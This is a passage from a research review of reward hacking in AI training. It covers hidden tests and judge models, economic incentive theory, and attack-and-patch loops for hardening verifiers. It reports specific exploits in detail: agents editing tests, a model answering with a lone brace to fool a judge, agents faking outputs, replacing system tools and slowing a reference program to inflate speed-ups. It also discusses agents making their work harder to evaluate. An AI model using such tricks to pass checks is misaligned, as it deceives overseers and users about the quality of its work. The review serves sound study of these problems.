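A check that uses different evidence has a better chance of catching what the others miss. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests with judge models on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, could cheat easily because they could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten, and had judge models read the finished code. People then reviewed the submissions that any of these methods flagged.

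The hidden tests were unreliable. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, programs that work for many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones.

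One likely reason is that the hidden tests were a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones, so a kind of input missing from one set was often missing from the other. The hidden tests did stop the crudest cheating. On problems with fair tests, no hack that produced wrong code passed every hidden test.

Judges that read the code did better. On the fair problems, the GPT-5 judge missed no known hack and wrongly flagged one submission. On nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, it missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two submissions. Both missed hacks involved an incorrect test case. The judge had the code but not the tests, so code written to match a wrong test looked like an honest mistake.

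The sample used to compare judges had only 12 known hacks, and a hack that every method missed would not be counted. Gabor and colleagues also note that other researchers found judges much less reliable on large codebases than on contest problems. None of the agents was learning from the judge's verdicts, so the result doesn't show how reliable the judge would be in training.

### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

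Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, used their verifiers to train models on maths problems. They started with programs that use fixed rules to compare a model's answer with the known one. When these programs accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the model had written the answer in an unexpected form.

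To recover those answers, the researchers added a small language model that judged only what the rules had rejected. Unlike in the stacks described so far, an answer now passes if either verifier accepts it. For a fixed set of answers, a verifier added this way can't reduce false passes and may increase them. If three independent verifiers each pass 10% of bad work, 27% of it gets through when any one of them can accept, compared with 0.1% when all three must accept.

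Adding an off-the-shelf model as a second verifier helped at first: the trained model averaged 58.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.1% with the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the second verifier to make it more accurate. Among the answers the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

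In training, this better verifier failed. After about 450 steps the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent check, found no matching improvement. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Its benchmark scores fell and training eventually collapsed. Training with the earlier, less accurate verifier had shown no such problem.

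Accuracy and resistance to exploits are separate properties, and improving one needn't harm the other. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of verifiers. Starting a wrong answer with a phrase such as a claim to know that it was correct fooled their fine-tuned verifier 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. Another verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, was more accurate than theirs, and the same trick fooled it only 0.2% of the time. An accuracy test uses the answers models ordinarily give, which include few tricks such as answering with a lone brace.

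### When reward rises and correctness falls

A shared blind spot also matters more in training than its size suggests. The stack from the start of this section passes 5% of bad work. If it accepts all good work and 20% of a model's attempts are good, about 17% of the accepted work is bad. If only 1% of the attempts are good, the same verifiers produce accepted work that is about 83% bad. Moya and colleagues call the bad fraction of accepted work the hacked share, and they analyse how it changes when the verifier stays fixed.

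Let *p* be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts and *q* the hacked share. The reward depends only on *p*, while the share of attempts that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 20% to 60%. The reward has gone up by 30 points, but correct work has fallen from 40% of attempts to 32%. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment,

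$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correct work lost as accepted answers shift towards fakes, and the right side is the correct work gained from higher acceptance. Acceptance never falls in their idealised version of training, so a developer who watches only the reward would see steady or improving results whichever side was larger.

The initial hacked share can decide the outcome. In a simple simulation, reward and correctness both improved when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. An extra verifier that lowers the initial hacked share could therefore be useful even if part of the blind spot remains.

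The researchers also produced the effect in a small language model. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong before them, so the model could pass by copying it. Before the main training, the model learned from examples, of which 30% were correct and 30% were fakes. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and applied a correction based on those audits, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. They had deliberately made the exploit easy by including it in every prompt and giving the model practice with it beforehand.

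### Which errors a model exploits

Most experiments can't measure the true quality of every answer during training, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built one that can in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why a set of written rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action by naming the features of the situation that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The researchers trained the model against this exact verifier and against seven kinds of flawed one, then used the exact verifier to score the results. The model's true score before training was 0.73.

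| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the named ones settle the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Recall only | Rewards naming relevant features, with no penalty for irrelevant ones | 0.69 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Random noise | Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.68 and 0.65 |
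| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell similar features apart | 0.84 and 0.81 |
| Language-model judge | Marks slightly too low | 0.87 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs. Under the sufficiency and recall verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations. In a typical case, it named eight features when only three mattered. The sufficiency verifier gave a score of 0.94 on new cases, while the true score was 0.67. Random noise did about as much damage in these runs, but the noisy verifier gave low scores, which would have warned a developer. The outcome-only verifier soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model had no differences between attempts to learn from, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect.

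The harmless flaws mostly raised or lowered the scores without changing which explanation scored higher. GRPO-style training compares attempts with one another, so it can tolerate a judge that lowers every score equally. The language-model judge's good result is weaker evidence because it comes from one run of 150 steps, and the exploit that Huang and colleagues saw appeared only after about 450 steps.

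Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these patterns before training by measuring how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. In the original runs, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of ranking error. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and models, these verifiers still did more damage, but the amount changed. The sufficiency verifier lowered the model's score by about 0.22 points in the original runs and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later ones, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

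Their results also suggest choosing the next verifier for a stack by what the current ones miss. Requiring both the sufficiency check and the recall check to pass wouldn't stop the padding, because an explanation that names every feature scores perfectly on both. A check that counts irrelevant features would lower its score.

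## Why might some part of quality always stay unchecked?

Choosing the next check is easy when researchers know exactly what a good explanation contains. Nobody has a complete list of what makes most other work good, so developers check some qualities and leave others unchecked. Economists studied this problem in employment decades earlier and found that rewarding the measurable part of a job can lead workers to do the rest worse.

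### Paying for what can be measured

If a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on everything else. Critics of such pay expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which standardised tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use this dispute to introduce their theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Factories that pay by the piece face a similar risk, because workers may let quality fall or wear out the machines to produce more. A reward changes how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

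How large the reward should be depends on how the tasks interact. Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills exactly and the teaching of higher-order thinking not at all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

*B*<sub>1</sub> is what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills, and *B*<sub>2</sub> is what it gains from a little more effort on thinking. *C*<sub>12</sub> measures how much an hour of work on basic skills adds to the difficulty of further work on thinking, and *C*<sub>22</sub> measures how much an hour of work on thinking adds to it.

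Suppose both gains are 10. If work on basic skills doesn't affect work on thinking, *C*<sub>12</sub> is zero and the school should pay the full 10. If both kinds of work tire the teacher equally, the ratio is 1 and the best bonus is zero. If work on basic skills makes work on thinking easier, *C*<sub>12</sub> is negative and the bonus should be above 10.

An AI agent's work on the checked parts of a task can either take effort away from the unchecked parts or improve them. Tokens the agent uses to pass tests are not available for documentation. But an agent that works to understand the code will probably write both a better fix and a clearer explanation of it.

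Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus for a task, even when it can be measured perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. A careless job is worthless to the homeowner. For a fixed wage, the builder will work a certain number of hours and divide them between speed and care as the homeowner asks. If there is any bonus for speed, the builder puts all the effort into speed. Suppose the job's value is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. Eight hours split evenly then produce a value of 16, while any number of hours spent only on speed produces zero.

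Reinforcement learning needs a score, so developers can't remove the incentive entirely, as an employer can by paying a fixed wage, but they can weaken it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if the rewards for cooperating with other drivers are much less reliable. Adding a verifier during training can therefore lower quality by drawing effort away from something unchecked.

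Employers can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to put the easily measured ones in one job and the rest in another, so that strong rewards in the first job don't draw effort away from the second. A developer could do this with two agents, one for code and one for documentation. Separation wouldn't work for the speed of the SymPy function, because whoever writes the fix also determines how fast it runs.

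Repeating the same kind of measurement doesn't check the parts of quality it misses. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and their risk. Averaging ten runs of an unreliable test suite reduces the risk, or random error, but not the distortion, because the suite still doesn't measure documentation.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps in rewards are as normal as gaps in contracts. Even a contract that seems complete, such as one to deliver a certain weight of peas next Tuesday for a certain price, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas. People can't foresee every case, and a court couldn't verify some of the terms they might want. People also leave gaps deliberately when they expect to know more later, much as developers plan to revise a reward.

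### A proof about AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. They make five assumptions:

- Work has *N* quality dimensions, and *N* is at least 2.
- The verifiers cover only *K* of them, and *K* is less than *N*.
- The agent's behaviour responds to its score.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort, such as computing time.
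- Each tool the agent can use adds a quality dimension, and so does some fixed share of the possible pairs of tools.

Their main result, Proposition 1, needs only the first four. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be how much the user values dimension *i*, and *r<sub>i</sub>* how much the score rewards it. A share λ of the agent's motivation comes from the score. The rest comes from goals that earlier training has already instilled, which the framework takes to match the user's. The agent then divides its effort as if each dimension had the effective weight

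$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if dimension } i \text{ is checked}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it is unchecked}\end{cases}$$

If λ is 80%, an unchecked dimension keeps 20% of its true weight. A checked dimension keeps more, because it also earns reward, so the agent shifts effort towards the checked dimensions. Each extra unit of effort on a dimension improves it by less than the one before, so the shift stops when the last unit brings the same effective gain on every dimension.

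Wang and Huang prove that an agent never puts more effort into an unchecked dimension of quality than the user would choose, because it would then have to put too much into every other dimension as well and would exceed its budget. When the best allocation puts some effort into every dimension, the unchecked ones get less than they should, and the work is worth less than it could be. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium that developers can't patch away. But much of what they call reward hacking is ordinary neglect and involves no exploit.

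### How much the neglect costs

Proposition 1 shows that there is a loss but not how large it is. Suppose the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort the agent puts into it. The user values all dimensions equally, and the score rewards the checked ones at their true weight. The effort budget averages 1 unit per dimension, so the ideal is to put 1 unit into each. If the score supplies 80% of the motivation, an unchecked dimension has a fifth of the effective weight of a checked one and gets 1/25 of the effort.

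| Dimensions | Checked | Quality of each checked one | Quality of each unchecked one | Total value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.21 | 0.24 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | – | 3.00 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 9.68 | 10 |

When nine of ten dimensions are checked, the unchecked one loses almost four-fifths of its quality, but the total falls by only 3.2%. Even an agent motivated only by the score would produce 9.49 out of 10. Some part of quality can therefore stay unchecked indefinitely with very little loss overall.

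The loss is small only if the unchecked dimension is no more important than the others. If it is worth five times as much as each of them, the total is 14 when the same budget could have produced 18.4, a loss of 24%. The loss is also larger if one bad dimension spoils the rest, as carelessness does in the builder's case. If the value of the work were the product of the ten qualities instead of their sum, the allocation in the last row would produce only about a third of the best possible value.

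### More tools, more to check

Wang and Huang's second result, Proposition 2, concerns agents with many tools. With *T* tools, the number of quality dimensions is at least

$$N(T) \ge T + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

where *a* is the share of pairs that interact, for example because one tool's output feeds into another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring 55 dimensions and 20 tools bring 210. Connecting one more tool costs about the same each time, while testing it against all the existing tools costs more each time. So unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that developers check falls towards zero.

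The last part of Proposition 2 makes a stronger claim, that an agent with enough tools will have greater distortion than any system with a given lower share of unchecked dimensions. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows without bound. This assumes that distortion always increases as coverage falls, for which they cite Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 shows only that incomplete coverage causes some loss, and doesn't compare different levels of coverage.

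The square-root example shows that the loss can shrink as coverage falls. In the table below, every pair of tools interacts and developers build three checks per tool.

| Tools | Quality dimensions | Share checked | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 55 | 55% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 210 | 29% | 23.6% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 5.9% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The loss peaks at about 25%, when developers check one dimension in six. As the share checked falls below that, the score draws away less of the total effort, and the agent directs the rest by its own goals. With no checks, every effective weight shrinks by the same factor, so the agent divides its effort ideally. In the three-dimension case, checking nothing gives the full 3, while checking one dimension gives 2.33. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage.

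The bottom row is only weak reassurance, because the framework assumes that the agent always spends its whole budget and already knows what the user values. An agent that no verifier had ever scored might do neither. The example still shows that unlimited growth doesn't follow from the five assumptions. Wang and Huang suggest giving one model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the quality dimensions that its evaluation leaves out. That experiment would help, but they leave it to future work.

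### Can one score cover everything?

One objection is that a single judge model could grade the whole job without listing its dimensions. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so *K* is 1 however large the judge is. But one score can cover many dimensions. In their own framework, the user's valuation is a single number, the weighted sum of all the quality dimensions. If a judge computed that sum correctly, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort exactly as the user wanted.

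An imperfect judge can also help. If it gave the third dimension in the example half the credit it deserved, the work would be worth 2.93 out of 3, compared with 2.67 if the judge ignored that dimension. But a single score gives little information about why the work lost points, so an agent may need many attempts to learn what the judge responds to.

Developers can test whether a score covers a dimension by deliberately making that dimension worse and seeing if the score falls. For SymPy, they could slow the function down and change nothing else. Wang and Huang recommend such experiments to estimate how heavily a reward model weights each dimension. They then compare these weights with the true ones to predict where an agent will do too much or too little. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, a reward model trained on their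 ratings will overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the agent will learn to flatter.

The number of dimensions is also partly a matter of choice. Wang and Huang accept this and reply that their results need only *K* to be less than *N*. That condition is enough for Proposition 1, but Proposition 2 is about the share of dimensions that developers check. An analyst could lower that share by splitting one unchecked dimension into several, without any change in the work. Also, not every pair of tools needs its own check, because one end-to-end test can detect any faulty handover between tools that spoils the final result. But it will miss a handover that leaves a stray file behind without affecting the result.

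Wang and Huang say evaluation could cover every dimension of quality in some fields, such as formal verification, where a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. They consider full coverage unrealistic for general AI.

### Overlap and good habits

Quality dimensions often improve together. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, a check on accuracy also raises coherence. If the unchecked dimension in the ten-dimension example gets half its quality from effort on the other nine, the loss falls from 3.2% to about 0.8%. Wang and Huang reply that this overlap reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, because some unchecked dimensions will overlap only partly with the checked ones.

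An agent may also do good work on an unchecked dimension because training has given it the habit. The next table uses ten equally valuable dimensions and varies how much of the agent's motivation comes from the score.

| Dimensions checked | Value lost if the score supplies 80% of the motivation | Value lost if it supplies 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16.8% | 5.1% |
| 9 of 10 | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Checking four more dimensions recovers 13.6 percentage points for the agent that depends heavily on its score, but only 3.9 points for the other agent. Wang and Huang call better coverage and better internal goals complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. In this example they are closer to substitutes, and the inequality Wang and Huang give for their claim implies the same. A developer who can't check a dimension may therefore get much of the benefit by training the agent to care about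 it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how people cope with incomplete contracts. In their example, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only the boxes. A person working under a contract that also didn't mention the vase would walk around it. They know that other people would blame them for breaking it, and the law or custom would treat care as an implied term of the job.

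A fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" wouldn't replace this judgement. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies and there isn't time to go around, most people would want the robot to break the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict whether a community would consider an action wrong in the circumstances, and that count that against the action. Knowing how well a verifier can judge such unstated wishes requires separate evidence about what users mean by their requests.

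Wang and Huang reply that better habits don't end the problem, since new tools keep creating dimensions of quality that those habits don't yet cover. This is plausible, but unchecked work gets worse only if the new dimensions matter enough, and arrive fast enough, to outweigh what the agent has already learned.

### When neglect turns into damage

In the square-root example, an agent can at worst put no effort into an unchecked dimension, so the user misses out on some quality but loses nothing they already had. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies agents that can also use up what already exists.

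In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The agent can lower any attribute to a fixed floor, which frees resources for the others. If the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its floor.

That isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor may be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any limit under two conditions:

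- Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state of the world either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact, which means closed and bounded.
- The floor of at least one missing attribute is low enough.

A small example shows the role of the floor. Say that an agent's reward covers only its speed, *x*, and that each extra unit of speed costs one unit of the condition of the user's files, *y*. The user's utility is

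$$U = (1 - e^{-x}) + (1 - e^{-y})$$

and both attributes start at zero, so *U* is zero. Further gains in speed are worth less and less, while further damage to the files costs more and more. With one unit of extra speed, utility is about −1.1. With three units it is −18.1, and with five it is −146. If the files' condition can't fall below −3, the loss stops at 18.1, and if there is no floor, it never stops.

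How much harm an unchecked part of the work can do depends on what the agent can affect. An agent that skips the documentation at worst leaves the user without any, but one that deletes files to save time can destroy something valuable, which makes this kind of unchecked side effect more serious than neglect. Backups and limited permissions help even when no verifier checks the files, because they make the worst outcome less bad.

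Once the missing attribute is added to the reward, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions no longer hold, but that doesn't guarantee a good result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that include everything people care about but trade those things off at the wrong rates. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the reward puts too much weight on meals, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely.

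Cross and colleagues prove that the danger depends on the efficient outcomes, those where one attribute can improve only if another gets worse. If people would hate one of these outcomes, some reward that rises with every attribute will lead a strong enough optimiser to it. If all the efficient outcomes are acceptable, no such reward will lead it to an outcome people would hate. The theorem shows when harmful rewards exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

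Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider much more capable agents. They agree that most known reward hacks did little harm and that developers could usually fix the objective. They worry about a fixed objective based only on outcomes, in a world where almost every possible outcome is nearly worthless to people. An agent acting at random would barely change such a world. A coding agent for an energy grid, for instance, needs considerable skill even to get a change accepted. But a highly capable agent could reach the outcome that scores best, which would probably be one of the nearly worthless ones.

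Marklund and colleagues describe conditions under which a designer can prevent this only by limiting the agent's capability or by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want. However, their agent finds the best available strategy, whereas Lyu and colleagues found that a model in training can miss even a very easy exploit.

### Changing the reward along the way

These results about large losses mostly concern a fixed reward that the agent keeps optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show what can happen when people revise the reward. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because users' attention is limited.

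Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. At first this raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. If the system keeps optimizing for the same reward, diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, and the total drops to 14.1.

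Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining if they reward whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use, and update the reward as those attributes change. So AI work can keep improving even if the checks are always incomplete, provided developers keep changing what they check. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the reward. If the agent might give up a lot of an unrewarded attribute for a tiny gain in reward, the only option that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

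Another solution is to hold everything outside the reward constant, so that any increase in the reward is a real improvement. Combining this with regular revisions leads to the best possible outcome in the model. But it is hard to keep an agent from affecting the many things that nobody has written down.

Revising a reward also depends on people noticing what has gone wrong, and Wang and Huang conjecture that this gets harder as agents improve. They distinguish a Goodhart regime, where an agent neglects whatever its verifiers don't cover, from a Campbell regime, where it also makes its work harder to evaluate. An agent could do this by producing longer and more intricate work, without tampering with a verifier's code.

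One argument is that an agent with little capability gains most by putting all its effort into the work. As the agent becomes more capable, extra effort on the work brings smaller gains, and past some threshold the agent may gain more by weakening the evaluation. Further increases in capability could then make the results worse for its user.

Wang and Huang call these ideas conjectures. To complete a proof, they would still need to show that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation changes with capability in the way their argument requires. They also assume that a verifier covers no more of the work, and perhaps less, as agents become more capable. This may be true of a fixed verifier, but developers can also use better models to build better verifiers. Researchers could test the conjecture by giving agents of increasing capability the same task and verifiers, then using held-out checks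 to see whether the verifiers' judgements become less accurate.

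## What happened when verifiers were attacked and patched on purpose?

Developers can fix only the gaps in a verifier that they know about. In 2026, several teams had AI models attack verifiers to find unknown gaps, and had other models patch the gaps they found.

Zhong and colleagues first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for terminal agents, which do jobs such as repairing a script or setting up a server by typing commands. They asked three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass each task's tests without doing the task, and did not show them the tests. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

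A model told to cheat may still solve the task honestly, so Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, used a judge model to check the 4,848 attempts that passed. About a quarter were honest solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 honest solutions and 1,119 hacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 38 honest solutions and 1,495 hacks. An audit that skips this check can badly overstate the problem. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 28 of the 91 passing "exploits" from one attacker were the correct fix.

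The share of hackable tasks is still uncertain. The benchmarks overlap, so the total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice. Zeng and colleagues later recounted and found 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, the count rose from 13 to 47. Even the higher figures leave out any exploit that the three models didn't find.

Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 hacks into 11 overlapping classes, including these:

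| What the agent did | Hacks |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests with code that had no real logic | 2,243 |
| Fabricated the expected output | 1,071 |
| Met the letter of the instructions but not their purpose | 849 |
| Read the tests or the answers | 529 |
| Replaced system tools or libraries | 428 |
| Manipulated timers, counters or scores | 236 |

In one task, for example, the agent had to write a script that judges a disk's health from diagnostic data. The test files' names contained words like "healthy" and "failing", so the agent wrote a script that read the names and ignored the data.

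Blocking one exploit often leaves others open. For a task that required a working virtual display, the models found three fakes: empty software packages, a process that did nothing, and a program that printed the screen sizes the test checked for.

### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong and colleagues therefore built a loop that attacks and patches the same verifier many times. It uses three AI agents:

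- The hacker tries to pass without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the verifier robust.
- The fixer studies a successful attack and changes the verifier to block it.
- The solver attempts the task honestly against the changed verifier. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and the fixer tries again.

They also gave the loop two advantages. The hacker could read the verifier's code, and fixers working on different tasks could share their patches instead of each solving the same problem.

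Reading the verifier's code helped the hacker find subtler flaws. In KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips, a program's score is the running time of a reference program divided by its own. On one task, the hacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the verifier reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. Hackers found this exploit twice with access to the code and never in 49 attempts without it.

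The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. For the final test, Zhong and colleagues used two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which could not read the verifier's code. The experiment therefore measures whether having more information about the verifier can make up for a weaker model's lack of skill.

### One verifier for a hundred tasks

KernelBench suits this method because its 100 basic tasks share one verifier, which checks a program's output and then times it. A patch for one task can therefore protect the other 99. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on all 100 tasks but tested the result on only one, a matrix multiplication. The final verifier for that task combined patches from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself.

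The test used 133 attacks in which Gemini 3.1 Pro followed one of 15 publicly documented strategies, 49 attacks without such hints, and 49 honest solutions. The researchers scored the same programs against each version of the verifier. The table shows how many passed the verifier as the loop left it, and how many passed after a later repair relaxed two of its defences.

| Version of the verifier | Documented attacks | Attacks without hints | Honest solutions |
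|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Iteration 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Iteration 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Iteration 13 (final), as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 13 (final), relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Progress was uneven. In the relaxed versions, the success rate of attacks without hints rose from 2% at iteration 2 to 61% at iteration 5. Both versions were tested on the same 49 programs, so the rise was not due to better attacks. At least 29 of the programs failed against the earlier version but passed against the later one. Claude Opus 4.7's attacks had a 2% success rate at both iterations.

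At iteration 5, the unrelaxed verifier had an attack success rate near zero, but it also rejected every honest solution. The two defences that blocked honest work also stopped most of Gemini's attacks. By iteration 8, the loop had added enough other defences that relaxing those two let no attacks through.

The loop did not detect the wrongful rejections because, to save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver on KernelBench with a fixed reference solution. That solution never used the standard method of loading custom graphics code, which the task instructions recommend. One defence disabled a tool that this method needs. The other ran every timed trial in a new thread, which broke programs that set up their own connection to a mathematics library. The reference solution still passed, so the loop accepted both changes.

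At iteration 11 a fixer happened to test its work with a more typical solution, found that it failed, and narrowed the first defence. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions and 22% of Claude's. Two rounds later the fixer undid this change by copying the broader defence back from the shared patches, which had spread this mistake as well as good fixes. The final repair took a single request to Gemini 3 Flash, which was given the verifier and one honest solution that failed.

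The attack success rate in the final test stayed at zero from iteration 8, but the test no longer detected weaknesses that a hacker with the code could still find. The hacker inside the loop kept finding new exploits until the run ended after 14 rounds.

A loop that stops by itself can be even more misleading. When the researchers removed access to the code and the shared patches, the loop stopped after two rounds and classified its verifier as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attacks without hints, the same rate as against the original verifier. If an attack works one time in five, three independent attempts will all fail about half the time.

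Zeng and colleagues later ran new attacks on 53 KernelBench tasks, using a newer version of the loop. When attackers could read the hardened verifier's code and had three attempts per task, they beat the verifier at least once on 76% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model.

In one of those tasks, averaging the numbers in a large array, the exploits changed from round to round. The hacker first tampered with the saved reference answers, then copied them, then altered the reference program. After patches blocked these exploits, it returned correct answers during the correctness check and zeros during the timed runs. The fixer made the verifier check the timed runs too, so the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then supplied new numbers for every run.

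The next three attacks failed, and the loop labelled the verifier robust. In the separate final test, Claude Opus 5 got past it in a new way, by moving the calculation to the computer's main processor, where the graphics chip's timer didn't count it.

### Seventy-seven tasks with less in common

Terminal-Bench tasks have much less in common than KernelBench tasks. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, so a fixer can share only the general code around those tests. Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 of these tasks, this time with an AI solver as part of the process, and tested them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

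| Attempts that passed | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Documented attacks | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

Even after hardening, at least one of three attacks without hints succeeded on 30% of the tasks. Hardening was less effective against the eight documented attacks, which human researchers had devised. Each interfered with the environment the tests ran in, for example by replacing a program the tests relied on. The most effective one succeeded 87% of the time before hardening and 73% afterwards. Zhong and colleagues point out that agents had not used these attacks in the wild, and that attacks models invent themselves are closer to what happens in training.

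Some of the honest attempts failed because the model made mistakes, so the 76% figure depends on the model as well as the verifier. But the same model attempted the same tasks before and after hardening, so the drop of 11 percentage points suggests that hardening made the verifiers reject more good work. On one task, to repair a statistical program, agents had faked the signal that the program had finished its calculation. The fixer blocked this by comparing the program's intermediate results with a reference, but the new test also failed honest repairs that solved a slightly different version of the equations.

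Requiring a solver to pass once can't prevent this, because it guarantees only that at least one honest solution still gets through, and other equally good ones may be rejected.

Patches can also help attackers. In another version of the experiment, the fixers shared patches but the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code. Hardening raised the success rate of documented attacks from 43% to 51%, counting only attacks that a judge model confirmed. The researchers think the hacker never discovered attacks of this kind, so the fixers left those weaknesses unpatched while adding new code that the attacks could exploit.

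Repairing a benchmark can also raise scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including instructions that were too narrow and tests that checked too little. After they published the fixes as version 2.1, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, and their ranking hardly changed.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

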